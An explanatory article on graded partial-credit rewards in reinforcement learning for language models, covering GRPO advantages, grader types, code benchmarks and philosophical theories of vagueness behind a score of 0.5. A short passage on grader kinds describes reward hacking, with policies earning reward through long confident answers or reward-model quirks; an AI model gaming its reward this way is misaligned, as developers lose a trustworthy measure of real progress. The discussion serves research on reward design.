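# Graded credit for borderline task success in reward models and graders

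## Graders, reward models and outcomes that partly succeed

In reinforcement learning, graded credit is a reward between 0 and 1 for an outcome that is neither a clear success nor a clear failure. During this kind of training, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. After a first, much larger stage of training on text, AI developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models' conversation, mathematics, programming, and work as agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision.

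The numbers come from a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. The grader compares each outcome with a specification, which states what counts as success. Sometimes the comparison has only two possible results. The primes below 20 add up to 77, so an answer of 76 is wrong, and a binary reward (1 for full success, 0 for everything else) is enough. But people also ask AI systems for summaries, research plans and changes to large programs, and many of those outcomes neither clearly meet the specification nor clearly miss it. The grader's designer still has to decide how to score them, and those scores affect what the model learns to do in training.

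### How a score becomes behavior

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For any prompt, the policy gives a probability to every response it might produce, and training shifts those probabilities. The policy produces some responses, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) so that the better responses become more probable. Then the cycle starts again. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the whole family of "policy gradient" algorithms to one line:

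$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $a$ is the response, $\theta$ is the parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that response. The term with $\nabla$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the response more likely. $\Psi$ is a single number for how good the response was. A positive $\Psi$ makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude means a larger step. The grader's assessment affects the policy only through this number, so a score of 0.5 carries no information about why the grader gave it.

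The raw reward can serve as $\Psi$, but it makes training noisy. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a failure with reward 0 doesn't change the policy, and training pushes it to make every other response more likely, whether mediocre or good. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, usually some average reward. The difference, called the advantage, is how much better a response did than the policy's responses do on average. As Lambert explains, subtracting a baseline can reduce the variance of the update without changing its expected value.

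Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes its baseline from the policy's own attempts. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the response with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. In words, this is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Only differences within the group count, and *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives this as the reason why the method still works when successes are rare. If all the scores are the same, there is nothing to learn from the group. The spread is then zero, and the version of the formula in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related algorithm,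 has a small constant that prevents a division by zero.

If the policy answers a prompt four times and the grader gives 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the half-successful response has an advantage of about +0.30, so training makes it more likely. Under a binary reward that scored it 0, its advantage would be about −0.58, and training would make it less likely. The advantage of a 0.5 also depends on the other responses in the group: it is −1.73 alongside three full successes and +1.73 alongside three failures. A full success alongside three failures would also get +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

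So half the reward does not generally mean half the encouragement, though it can under a different algorithm. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to stop dividing by the standard deviation, since this inflates the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Without the division, a lone 0.5 among three zeros gets an advantage of 0.375 and a lone 1 gets 0.75, the two-to-one ratio one would naively expect. Lambert notes a drawback, which is that prompts on which only one or two attempts succeed, often the hardest and most instructive ones, then carry less weight.

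### The kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an answer checker. The prompt asks the model to put its final answer in a marked place, and a short program extracts the answer and compares it with the right one. For code, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on known inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. For example, a function for Fibonacci numbers should return 55 for the tenth. Lambert describes two ways to score the tests. The common one gives 1 if all tests pass and 0 if any fails, but some developers give partial credit in proportion to the number of tests passed.

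A program of this kind cannot score an explanation of opportunity cost (Lambert's example), because clarity and helpfulness have no right answer to compare with. Developers instead train a reward model on human or AI judgments to output a numerical reward. In the standard method, raters choose the better of two responses, and the reward model learns scores whose differences predict those choices through the Bradley-Terry model. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so no point on the scale means "half a success".

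A less common type, the outcome reward model, is trained on responses labeled right or wrong and outputs the probability that a response is correct. For this type, a score of 0.5 does have a meaning, but it is even odds that the answer is right, not that the answer is half right.

The last kind of grader is an AI judge, a language model that scores a response according to written instructions. These instructions are often a rubric, a list of criteria, usually with weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. One rubric that Lambert reprints is for grading suggestions for a museum exhibit. Its first criterion requires exactly five artifacts, which the judge can count. Another requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity, which cannot be checked by counting.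 Shan and Shao note that rubrics are written in ordinary language, so their ambiguities carry over into the reward.

All of these graders give the policy a score that usually, but not always, tracks what the developer wants, such as correct code or a useful explanation. Reward hacking is gaining reward in ways that do not achieve what the developer meant the reward to measure. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and rare words that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Unlike a policy that has memorized its training examples, a policy that hacks the reward also scores better on new prompts, but its higher scores no longer reflect progress toward the developer's goal. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable with learned reward models and much milder with answer checkers and unit tests.

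### A benchmark with a vague success condition

Unit tests also miss problems, as METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) showed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go into their projects, to review 296 code changes by AI agents. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their reviews. Some had bad style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem at all.

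*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses the maintainer's decision as its standard. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the previous version as testing whether a change is good enough to merge, beyond passing tests. "Good enough to merge" has no precise threshold, and the prompts deliberately leave much unstated. For instance, an agent that fixes a bug in one place should also find the same bug in a neighboring place that the prompt doesn't mention.

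To score solutions, Cognition kept the method that Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) described for the first version in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Maintainers write a rubric for each task and divide its criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, it receives the weighted total of the items it passes. For some items, an AI judge scores the quality of the code, and the grader converts that score to a pass or fail using a threshold before computing the weighted total.

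The choice of blockers can decide whether a solution fails. One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, and for its use everywhere in the program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the new function for the first line and used the old mechanism for the rest. The user sees the same text either way, but the code would go wrong if someone later changed where the function sends its output. The maintainer had treated this flaw as a blocker, so the solution failed. If it had been a non-blocker, the solution would have lost only part of its score. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions are subjective. They require each task's author to write four solutions aimed at different scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric separates better solutions from worse ones.

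When FrontierCode 2.0 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 45.5%. That average mixes zeros with fractional scores, so it could come from a model that writes flawless changes about half the time, or from one that clears the blockers more often but always leaves some flaws.

### Five sources of a middling score

In a smaller example, an agent must summarize a report in "about 200 words" and cover its five main findings. It writes 230 words and covers four of the findings, and the grader gives it 0.5. That score could have come about in at least five ways.

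One kind of partial success is partial completion, where some separable parts of the task are clearly done and others clearly are not. For example, a summary that should include five findings includes only four. Everyone can see which findings are present, and a grader that counts them would give four fifths for this part of the task.

The length raises a different difficulty. The grader knows that the summary has 230 words, 15% over the target, and no further fact about the summary would help decide whether that is "about 200 words". The phrase clearly applies to a text of 205 words and clearly doesn't apply to one of 400, but 230 is a borderline case, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Philosophers call this vagueness, and they disagree about whether "about 200" has a hidden exact limit, holds to a degree, or has no settled answer at 230. The specification doesn't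 give a limit, though the grader can impose one, such as 220.

A grader can also give the same score because it has not checked a fact. Suppose one of the four findings includes a percentage, and the grader has not looked up whether the report gives the same figure. The figure is either right or wrong, so a score of 0.5 expresses the grader's credence, its degree of belief that the figure is right. A quick check of the report would move the score close to 0 or 1.

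*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. Instructions are ambiguous if they do not give enough information to settle on one interpretation, and vague if they do not make clear where to draw the line. The paper's example of ambiguity is whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read it as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan, and a Dutch reader as a slur from the Second World War. In the summary task, "200 words" may or may not include headings. If headings take up 30 of the 230 words, the summary hits the target exactly on one reading and is a borderline case on the other. Asking whoever wrote the task which reading they meant would remove the ambiguity but might leave the vagueness.

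Finally, the 0.5 may be an average over raters who disagree. If five of ten people accept the summary and five reject it, the mean is 0.5 even though none of them thought it half good. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed the AI agents' changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told who wrote them. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes. Yet when they rated how far each of these had come toward being mergeable, the average was about 90%, and about 85% of the changes got 80% or more. METR reads this as a sign that the last stretch depends on personal judgment. Part of the gap may come from the setup, since the reviewers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. Still, a rating of 90% of the way to mergeable does not mean a 90% chance of being merged.

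Disagreement also differs from the other four because one of them often causes it. Raters may disagree because the wording is vague, because they read it differently, or because one of them miscounted. Guerdan and colleagues stress that the first two carry information about the task, while the third is an error, and an average does not show which occurred. In their simulation, some questions had more than one correct answer. Graders that accepted only one answer underestimated the model's true performance, and the underestimate grew with the share of such questions.

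In practice, a single score can have several of these origins. The summary as delivered is certainly incomplete and of borderline length, and it may also contain an unchecked figure. In the policy update, a 0.5 in a given group yields the same advantage whether it stands for a missing finding, a vague word, a fact that nobody looked up, an unresolved interpretation or a split panel. The grader's designer has to decide beforehand when a borderline result should get a fractional score and what that fraction should mean.

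## What makes a case borderline: degrees of truth, hidden boundaries and other accounts

A summary of 230 words is a borderline case of "about 200 words", and counting the words again will not change that. Philosophers have argued about such cases since antiquity because of a paradox that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived around 400 BCE. His example was a heap of grain, so philosophers call the paradox the sorites, after the Greek word for heap. It works equally well with word counts:

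1. A summary of 200 words is about 200 words long.
2. For any number n, if a summary of n words is about 200 words long, so is a summary of n + 1 words.
3. Therefore, a summary of 400 words is about 200 words long.

The first statement is obviously true and the third is obviously false. The second also looks true, since it would be odd to accept 217 words as "about 200" and reject 218. But if you start from the first statement and apply the second 200 times, you reach the third.

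The natural response is to reject the second statement. But in ordinary logic, if that statement is false, then for some number n, a summary of n words is about 200 words long and a summary of n + 1 words is not. "About 200" does not seem to have such an exact limit. Theories of vagueness differ mainly in how they accept or avoid this conclusion, and they lead to different views of what a grader's 0.5 could mean.

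### Cases that more inquiry could settle

The philosopher Roy Sorensen distinguishes relative borderline cases, which one method of inquiry leaves open but another could settle, from absolute borderline cases, which no possible method could settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She can calculate his body mass index (his weight in kilograms divided by the square of his height in meters) and count him as obese if it exceeds 30. If she is still in doubt, she can consult a weight-for-height chart, although such charts ignore how much of the weight is muscle. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no test could settle whether he is obese.

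A grader who glances at a 204-word summary may be unsure whether it is about 200 words long, but counting the words would remove the doubt, whereas a 230-word summary would still be borderline after a count. A fractional score for the 204-word summary would only show that the grader hadn't counted the words.

It is easy to conclude too early that a question has no definite answer. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, as the encyclopedia points out, even though the boundary seems indefinite. Similarly, a grader might give half credit for "handles large files" because "large" is vague, even though the project's documentation states a size.

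A grader can also end the doubt by imposing a limit, such as 220 words. This limit is a new criterion. It can be simple, useful and close to ordinary usage, but it does not reveal what "about 200" meant. People who use an ambiguous word can say which of its meanings they had in mind, but they cannot make a vague word like "child" literally mean "anyone under 18" just by intending it.

### Degrees of truth and the closeness principle

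Degree theorists avoid the exact limit by denying that every statement is either true or false. They hold that a statement about a borderline case is true to a degree between 0 and 1. Lotfi Zadeh, Joseph Goguen and others developed the mathematics, usually called fuzzy logic, from the 1960s on. Suppose that "about 200 words" is fully true of summaries of 200 to 205 words, and that each extra word lowers its degree of truth by 0.02, so that it is fully false from 255 words on. It is then true of the 230-word summary to degree 0.5.

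On this scale, no single extra word turns a summary that is about 200 words long into one that is not. The second statement of the sorites is slightly wrong at every step between 205 and 255 words, because each added word lowers the degree of truth by 0.02. An error that small is easy to overlook, but fifty of them add up to the full difference between true and false.

In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, Nicholas Smith (2008) argues that any accurate theory of vagueness needs degrees of truth. His argument rests on what he calls closeness. In the version that Weatherson (2004) criticizes in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, a word is vague if, whenever two things are very similar in the respects that matter for the word, applying the word to one is very similar in truth to applying it to the other. The only respect that matters for "tall" is height, and for "about 200 words" it is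 the word count.

Closeness is weaker than tolerance, the principle behind the sorites. Under tolerance, a tiny difference never changes whether a word applies, so the truth must stay the same from each word count to the next, all the way to 400. Closeness lets the truth change slightly at each step. Closeness therefore explains why the second statement is so tempting, without leading to the false conclusion.

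It also explains why a degree theorist would want a score without jumps. If "about 200 words" can only be true or false, somewhere in the series two summaries that differ by one word get opposite values. Smith calls this the jolt problem. In an example from Štěpánek's *Three-Valued Plurivaluationism and the Higher-Order Vagueness* (2019), two people are 1.86235 and 1.86234 meters tall. If the line falls between them, a two-valued theory gives "is tall" a value of 1 for the first person and 0 for the second, while a degree theory might give 1 and 0.9997. A grader with a 220-word limit likewise gives opposite scores to summaries of 220 and 221 words, but on the sloping scale their scores differ by 0.02.

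The principle does not fix the shape of the slope, since, as Štěpánek notes, equal increases in height need not bring equal increases in truth. It also does not apply to precise criteria. If the specification is "no more than 220 words", a jump between 220 and 221 is correct. And because the principle concerns truth, it does not settle whether a summary that half meets the criterion should get half the reward.

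Philosophers also disagree about how many degrees of truth are necessary. Smith leaves open whether the number is infinite or just large, but he rules out three. He argues that true and false are as far apart as possible, so no single value can be very close to both, and a scale of 1, 0.5 and 0 only replaces one big jump with two. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2024) reply in *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth* that this depends on what the middle value means. If 0.5 is a separate verdict, such as "indeterminate", there is a jump on either side of it. But 0.5 could instead mark the cases where a competent speaker may answer either "yes" or "no". A summary with the value 1 and its neighbor with the value 0.5 can then both receive the answer "yes", so the verdict need not change suddenly. Their reply makes a three-level scale easier to defend, but in the policy update described earlier, a drop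 in reward from 1 to 0.5 is still large, whatever 0.5 means.

### Too much precision

The best-known objection to degree theory is that its numbers are too exact for the words they describe. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) traces the complaint to the philosopher Susan Haack. She wrote in 1979 that fuzzy logicians no longer have to decide whether a man of 5 feet 10 inches is tall, but do have to decide that he is tall to degree 0.6 rather than 0.5. Likewise, nothing in the way people use "about 200" seems to make 0.5 rather than 0.55 the right value for the 230-word summary.

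The scale also has sharp lines at its ends. In the illustration, "about 200 words" is fully true at 205 words and less than fully true at 206, with no obvious reason for the decline to start there. Mark Sainsbury criticized replacing one sharp line with many, writing that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A degree theorist might answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that a straight line is a bad model of a circle but a polygon with many sides is a good one. This reply defends the numbers only as a useful model, which is a weaker claim than that the summary really has a degree of truth of 0.5.

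Smith accepts that no fact determines a single correct set of numbers. He holds that a vague language has many acceptable interpretations at once, each of which assigns a degree of truth to every statement. On one interpretation, the truth of "about 200 words" falls from 1 to 0 between 205 and 255 words, and the summary of 230 words gets 0.5. On another, it falls between 210 and 270 words, and the same summary gets about 0.67. Smith calls this view fuzzy plurivaluationism. He keeps the degrees because of closeness. If each interpretation instead drew a sharp line between true and false, the position of the line would vary, but every interpretation would still contain a jump from true to false.

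This answers the complaint about arbitrary numbers, but it raises the question of which interpretations are acceptable. Štěpánek points out that if "acceptable" is vague too, the problem recurs one level up. Williams (2011), in a review of the book titled *Nicholas JJ Smith*, reports Smith's answer that "acceptable interpretation" can lack a unique meaning without being vague. Williams admires the book but doubts this answer, because linguists' actual theories of meaning use plenty of ordinary, vague vocabulary. He also finds it implausible that some outright contradictions are half true, as Smith's rules for compound statements imply.

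Smith's reply implies that a borderline summary has a range of defensible scores. Two graders could give it 0.5 and 0.67 without disagreeing about anything, and the second decimal place depends as much on the grader's choice of scale as on the summary.

### Hidden boundaries

Epistemicists, including Timothy Williamson and Sorensen, accept the sharp boundary that degree theorists try to avoid. They hold that "about 200 words" has an exact limit, perhaps 228 words, which nobody can discover. On their view, a summary of 230 words either meets the criterion or does not. The second statement of the sorites is false, and ordinary logic needs no changes.

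Its appeal comes from rounding small probabilities down to zero. Suppose a grader knows that the limit lies somewhere from 205 to 254 words, with all fifty possibilities equally likely. The chance that the limit is exactly 217 words is 2%, which it is natural to treat as zero. But a grader who does this for all fifty numbers has concluded that there is no limit. Epistemicists sometimes make this point with bets, since a person who bets against each of the fifty possible limits is certain to lose one of the bets.

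Williamson explains our ignorance of the limit by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. To know something, a person has to be right by more than luck, so the belief must also be true in cases that the person could not tell apart from the actual one. Word counts themselves are easy to tell apart. But in Williamson's view, the limit depends on how a whole population uses the phrase, and a slight difference in usage, which no speaker would notice, could have moved it by a word. A grader can therefore know that 228 words is about 200 only if 229 words is too. If the limit is 228, then 229 words is not about 200, so the grader cannot know that 228 words is, and thus cannot know that the limit is 228. The same reasoning applies wherever the limit lies. Sorensen instead explains our ignorance by arguing that nothing in the world makes a borderline statement true or false, so there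 is nothing to detect.

Many critics grant that a sharp boundary is logically possible, but find it incredible that people's loose and inconsistent use of phrases like "about 200" could set a cutoff at an exact number of words. Williamson replies that meaning does not depend only on what people decide. Some boundaries may be more natural candidates for a word's meaning than others, and a statement is false by default if nothing makes it true. He compares the limit to the weather months from now, which nobody can predict because it depends on so many small causes.

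The comparison shows how a definite result can be unpredictable, but not that usage produces a definite result. The default rule is supposed to fill that gap, but it works only if usage definitely does or does not make each statement true. A critic who thinks usage is itself indefinite at 230 words will not accept this. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, considers such borders indefensible and suggests that fuzzy logic may do without them. Other philosophers point out that it is odd even to wonder about the limit. Hartry Field, for example, denies that a rational person could fear having just passed the exact point at which one becomes old.

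### Truth on every acceptable sharpening

Supervaluationists hold that speakers have never fully decided what a vague phrase means. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, illustrates this with an invented word, "nice", which applies to numbers above 15, does not apply to numbers below 13, and has no rule for the numbers in between. A specification can have the same kind of gap, for instance if its author accepts summaries of up to 205 words, rejects those of 255 or more, and never considers the lengths in between.

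An incomplete meaning can be made completely precise in many ways, called sharpenings. Each sharpening of "about 200 words" sets an exact upper limit. Fine's rule is that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening and false if it is false on every one. "This summary is about 200 words long" is therefore true of a 203-word summary and false of a 400-word one. For a 230-word summary, the statement is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so it is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap.

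Decisions about borderline cases constrain one another. If 230 words counts as about 200, then so does 225, just as a man with less hair than a bald man must also be bald. Fine calls such links penumbral connections, and they hold even when the statements they link are neither true nor false. A grader can use them to order borderline outcomes even when no outcome has a fixed score. If length is the only criterion, a summary of 225 words should never score below one of 230.

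Every sharpening has an exact limit, so the second statement of the sorites is false on every sharpening, and Fine's rule therefore makes it false. But the limit differs from one sharpening to another, so no statement of the form "the limit is n words" is true. Fine thinks this variation partly explains why the second statement is so tempting. He also notes that people resist exact cutoffs even where vagueness plays no part. For example, "If n straws do not break the camel's back, neither do n + 1" sounds right, even though one of the straws will break it.

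Critics find this evasive because a supervaluationist agrees that there is a largest number of words that counts as about 200, but denies that this means there is a sharp limit. Michael Tye objected that if a vague statement is like an ambiguous one, being true on every reading does not make it true, because the speaker has not yet said anything definite. Fine compares an ambiguous statement to several pictures on top of one another, and a vague one to a single unfinished picture with notes on how to complete it. The notes are then part of the vague phrase's present meaning, which weakens Tye's objection if Fine is right.

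Contextualists instead argue that the limit moves as people make judgments. Whenever someone compares two neighboring word counts, the standard shifts so that no limit falls between them. Each instance of the second statement then sounds true when someone considers it, but no single standard makes them all true. Diana Raffman predicted from this that people who judge a series of color patches from blue to green, then go back through it, would call some patches green on the way back that they had earlier called blue. She and two psychologists confirmed the effect in an experiment. If it carries over to grading, a grader who reads summaries in order of length may give the same 230-word summary different scores depending on whether the summaries are getting longer or shorter.

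### Where the borderline region begins

If 230 words is a borderline case of "about 200", any exact count for where the borderline cases start, such as 206 or 212, looks as arbitrary as an exact limit for "about 200" itself. The word "borderline" seems to have borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Twilight, for example, is on the border between day and night, and nobody can tell exactly when it begins.

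Higher-order vagueness is awkward for anyone who puts a middle category between true and false. The illustrative scale has a first length at which the degree of truth falls below 1, and a supervaluationist who accepts every limit from 205 to 254 words, and no others, has given the borderline cases two sharp boundaries. Fine answered in 1975 that there are several acceptable ways to choose the set of acceptable sharpenings, several acceptable ways to choose the set of those ways, and so on without end. Collins argues that supervaluationism, as the philosopher Rosanna Keefe defends it, still cannot accommodate higher-order vagueness. Epistemicists can treat higher-order vagueness as further ignorance, since the point where people's knowledge of the limit ends may be as hard to find as the limit itself.

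Some philosophers deny that the endless series exists. One argument that it does exist is that ruling on the borderline cases, for example by counting them all as "about 200", would not make the phrase precise, because it is also unclear which cases are borderline. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, finds this plausible but doubts that it establishes an infinite hierarchy. Skeptics also note that nobody talks about "borderline borderline" cases. Defenders reply that people rarely say "million million" either, and that such repetition is confusing but meaningful.

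The problem affects graders in practice even if the series stops early. Suppose a rubric awards 1 for lengths that are clearly about 200 words, 0 for lengths that clearly are not, and 0.5 for borderline lengths. The grader no longer has to decide whether 230 words is about 200, but now has to decide where the clear cases end and the borderline ones begin, both above and below the 0.5 band.

Fine has since given up his earlier theory, and in a later paper he describes vagueness as a feature of a whole range of cases rather than of any single one. Someone who goes through every length from 200 to 400 words has to suspend judgment somewhere, but there is no particular length at which everyone must. Williamson objects that the logic Fine builds on this idea rules out a greater number of innocent inferences than intuitionistic logic, which already gives up some of the ordinary rules. If Fine is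 right, no summary is borderline in isolation, so a grader who scores one summary at a time cannot tell from that summary alone whether it is borderline.

### What a score of 0.5 reports

All three main theories can produce the same number. On the illustrative scale, "about 200 words" is true of the 230-word summary to degree 0.5. A grader who considers fifty hidden limits from 205 to 254 words equally likely gives the summary a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, because 25 of those limits are 230 or higher. If the fifty limits are instead the acceptable sharpenings, the summary meets the criterion on exactly half of them. The three calculations also agree for every other word count, so nobody could tell from a grader's scores which theory the grader had in mind.

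A degree theorist treats a score of 0.5 as a fact about the outcome. On this view, the summary is halfway between meeting the criterion and missing it, and even a grader who knew everything would give it 0.5. Smith's version is weaker, because 0.5 is correct only relative to one of many acceptable interpretations.

For an epistemicist, the summary either fully meets the criterion or fully misses it, and a score of 0.5 is the grader's credence that it meets it. The score reflects the grader's ignorance, as it would if the criterion depended on a percentage that nobody had looked up, except that in a borderline case there is no way to find the answer.

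However, a credence does not have to concern a hidden fact. The AI researchers Richard Ngo and John Wentworth debated this on the forum LessWrong, after Ngo had argued that many statements are neither wholly true nor wholly false, such as the claim that a shop is 500 meters away, which may be approximately but not exactly true. Wentworth replied that the useful question is how large the error is, which is measured in meters, not in degrees of truth. He also argued that a person can be uncertain about what a statement means, and that some of this uncertainty could remain even after learning every physical fact. Ngo responded that there is often nothing to be uncertain about. For example, a friend who predicts human extinction may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count as extinct. But he agreed that degrees of truth do not help much with single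 statements, and said he mainly wanted them for comparing whole models of the world, such as a spherical Earth and a flat one. Wentworth's point about meters applies to the summary, since "30 words over" is more informative than 0.5.

Another option is to treat the score as a prediction about people. In 1907 the mathematician Émile Borel proposed representing a vague word by the probability that a speaker would apply it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with thresholds for "tall" that follow a bell curve around 180 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 5. A man of 180 centimeters has a 0.5 probability of exceeding the threshold, and a man of 185 centimeters has a probability of about 0.84. A developer can test such a prediction, unlike a hidden limit, by asking a hundred people whether 230 words is about 200.

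On Fine's original theory, a 0.5 is an artifact. The summary neither meets the criterion nor misses it, and the number appears only because the grader has to return one. Fine thought that values between 0 and 1 also lose information, since they cannot express that something is a clear borderline case. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, show how a supervaluationist can still give the number a meaning. They assign each sharpening a weight $w(e)$ for how well it fits the phrase's meaning, with all the weights adding up to 1, and define the value of a statement $A$ as the total weight of the sharpenings on which it is true:

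$$\text{value}(A) = \sum_{e \,:\, A \text{ is true on } e} w(e)$$

They allow this value to be read as a degree of truth or as a measure of how acceptable it is to believe the statement. Either way, it depends on the weights. With equal weights on the fifty limits, the 230-word summary gets 0.5, but a grader who thinks strict limits fit "about 200" better would give it less. Ordinary usage does not seem to settle which weights are right.

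## Whether a half-true success is worth half the reward

Suppose a grader gives the 230-word summary half the reward. A degree theorist can defend this score by arguing that "about 200 words" is true of the summary to degree 0.5 and that the reward should equal the degree of truth. An epistemicist can defend the same score without degrees of truth. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the grader has a credence of 0.5 that the summary is within the hidden limit, the summary's expected value is 0.5.

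The epistemicist uses the same calculation that philosophers use for bets. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise. For someone whose credence in rain is $x$, the expected payoff is $x \cdot £1 + (1-x) \cdot £0 = £x$, which suggests that the bet is worth £$x$ to that person.

The degree theorist's defense of partial reward tacitly assumes that an outcome's value is proportional to its degree of truth. The epistemicist's defense tacitly assumes that a grader should give a reward equal to the outcome's expected value.

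### Paying the expected value

The epistemicist's premise is reasonable for facts that nobody has checked. Suppose a hundred summaries each contain a percentage that the grader has not looked up, and about half are correct. Giving every summary 0.5 produces about the same total reward as checking them all and giving 1 to the correct ones, without the work of checking.

Even then, the calculation depends on failure being worth 0. A wrong percentage may mislead the reader and be worse than no summary. If an error is worth −1, the expected value at even odds is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the grader should give a reward of 0.

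Hidden boundaries raise two further problems. The first is that the errors don't cancel, as they roughly do with unchecked percentages, where the grader gives some summaries too much credit and others too little. A hundred summaries of 230 words are all on the same side of the limit. If the limit is 228 words, all of them fail, and a grader who gives each one 0.5 gives too much credit every time. The second problem is that no check could reveal this.

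A hidden limit also has no obvious connection with usefulness. If the limit is 228 words, a summary of 228 words succeeds and one of 229 fails, but no reader would care about the difference. The expected value is therefore 0.5 only if someone wants the criterion met for its own sake, wherever the limit is.

### Smith's expected truth value

A grader may also face vagueness and ignorance together, for instance when it has only estimated the length of a summary and the likely lengths are borderline. In 2010 Smith proposed a single formula for such cases. A person's degree of belief in a statement $S$ is the degree of truth that the person expects $S$ to have:

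$$\text{belief}(S) = P(w_1)\,S'(w_1) + \dots + P(w_n)\,S'(w_n)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the situations the person considers possible, $P(w_i)$ is the probability the person gives each one, and $S'(w_i)$ is the degree of truth of $S$ in that situation. Suppose a grader thinks a summary has 230 words with probability 0.8 and 240 words with probability 0.2. On the illustrative scale, "about 200 words" is true of these lengths to degrees 0.5 and 0.3. The grader's degree of belief should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46.

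If none of the possible situations is borderline, every degree of truth is 0 or 1, and the formula gives an ordinary probability. If the person knows all the relevant facts, only one situation remains, and the degree of belief equals the degree of truth.

Smith wants a single number because he understands a degree of belief as the strength of a person's tendency to act as if the statement were true. Someone who meets a possibly dangerous dog cannot both back away slowly and run off screaming, whatever mix of vagueness and ignorance causes the fear. A grader similarly has to return one score.

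He considers it irrational to place an ordinary bet on a vague statement, because nothing would settle the bet. But he describes another kind of bet, in which the winnings depend on how true the statement is. Graded credit for a borderline success is a reward of this kind. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe objects that such bets are unworkable in practice because there would be no way to settle the result. A grader can settle it by announcing a number, but the grader is then deciding the degree of success rather than finding it out.

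### Different judges and different wants

One of the two main objections to Smith's formula that Keefe published in 2017 is that it does not allow for differences between judges. Suppose Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, and Tek is borderline tall. Bob uses the word "tall" more generously than Cam, so it is natural to say that he believes "Tek is tall" to a higher degree. But neither of them is uncertain about any relevant fact, so Smith's formula gives both a degree of belief equal to the sentence's actual degree of truth.

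A defender might answer that ordinary probabilities also rest on objective truth values. Keefe replies that an ordinary probability still depends on a person's own judgment, through the weight they give each situation. In Smith's formula, that judgment has no role once the person knows the facts. Keefe thinks the formula would have to use the degree of truth that the person judges a statement to have. It could then describe two graders who give 0.5 and 0.6 to a summary that both know is 230 words long, but it would no longer guarantee that either score matches how true the criterion is.

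Her other objection is that people's tendencies to act need not follow degrees of truth. She adapts the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's example of someone who wants coffee. That person may have no use for a drink halfway between coffee and tea, and may not find the mixtures more tempting as they get closer to coffee. A drink that is coffee to degree 0.5 would then be worth nothing to this person, rather than half as much as a cup of coffee.

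One could reply that the person really wants something that is definitely coffee. Keefe accepts that this may work here, but points out that other patterns of desire are just as reasonable. Someone might happily drink a mixture that is almost coffee but lose interest quickly as the share of tea grows. The strength of their desire then matches neither how far the drink is coffee nor how far it is definitely coffee.

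Smith gives the example of a person choosing between tall candidates on the principle "the taller the better". Keefe answers that the chooser only needs to compare heights, so the word "tall" is unnecessary. Similarly, if a client wants summaries as close to 200 words as possible, the grader can compute the score from the word count without determining how true "about 200" is.

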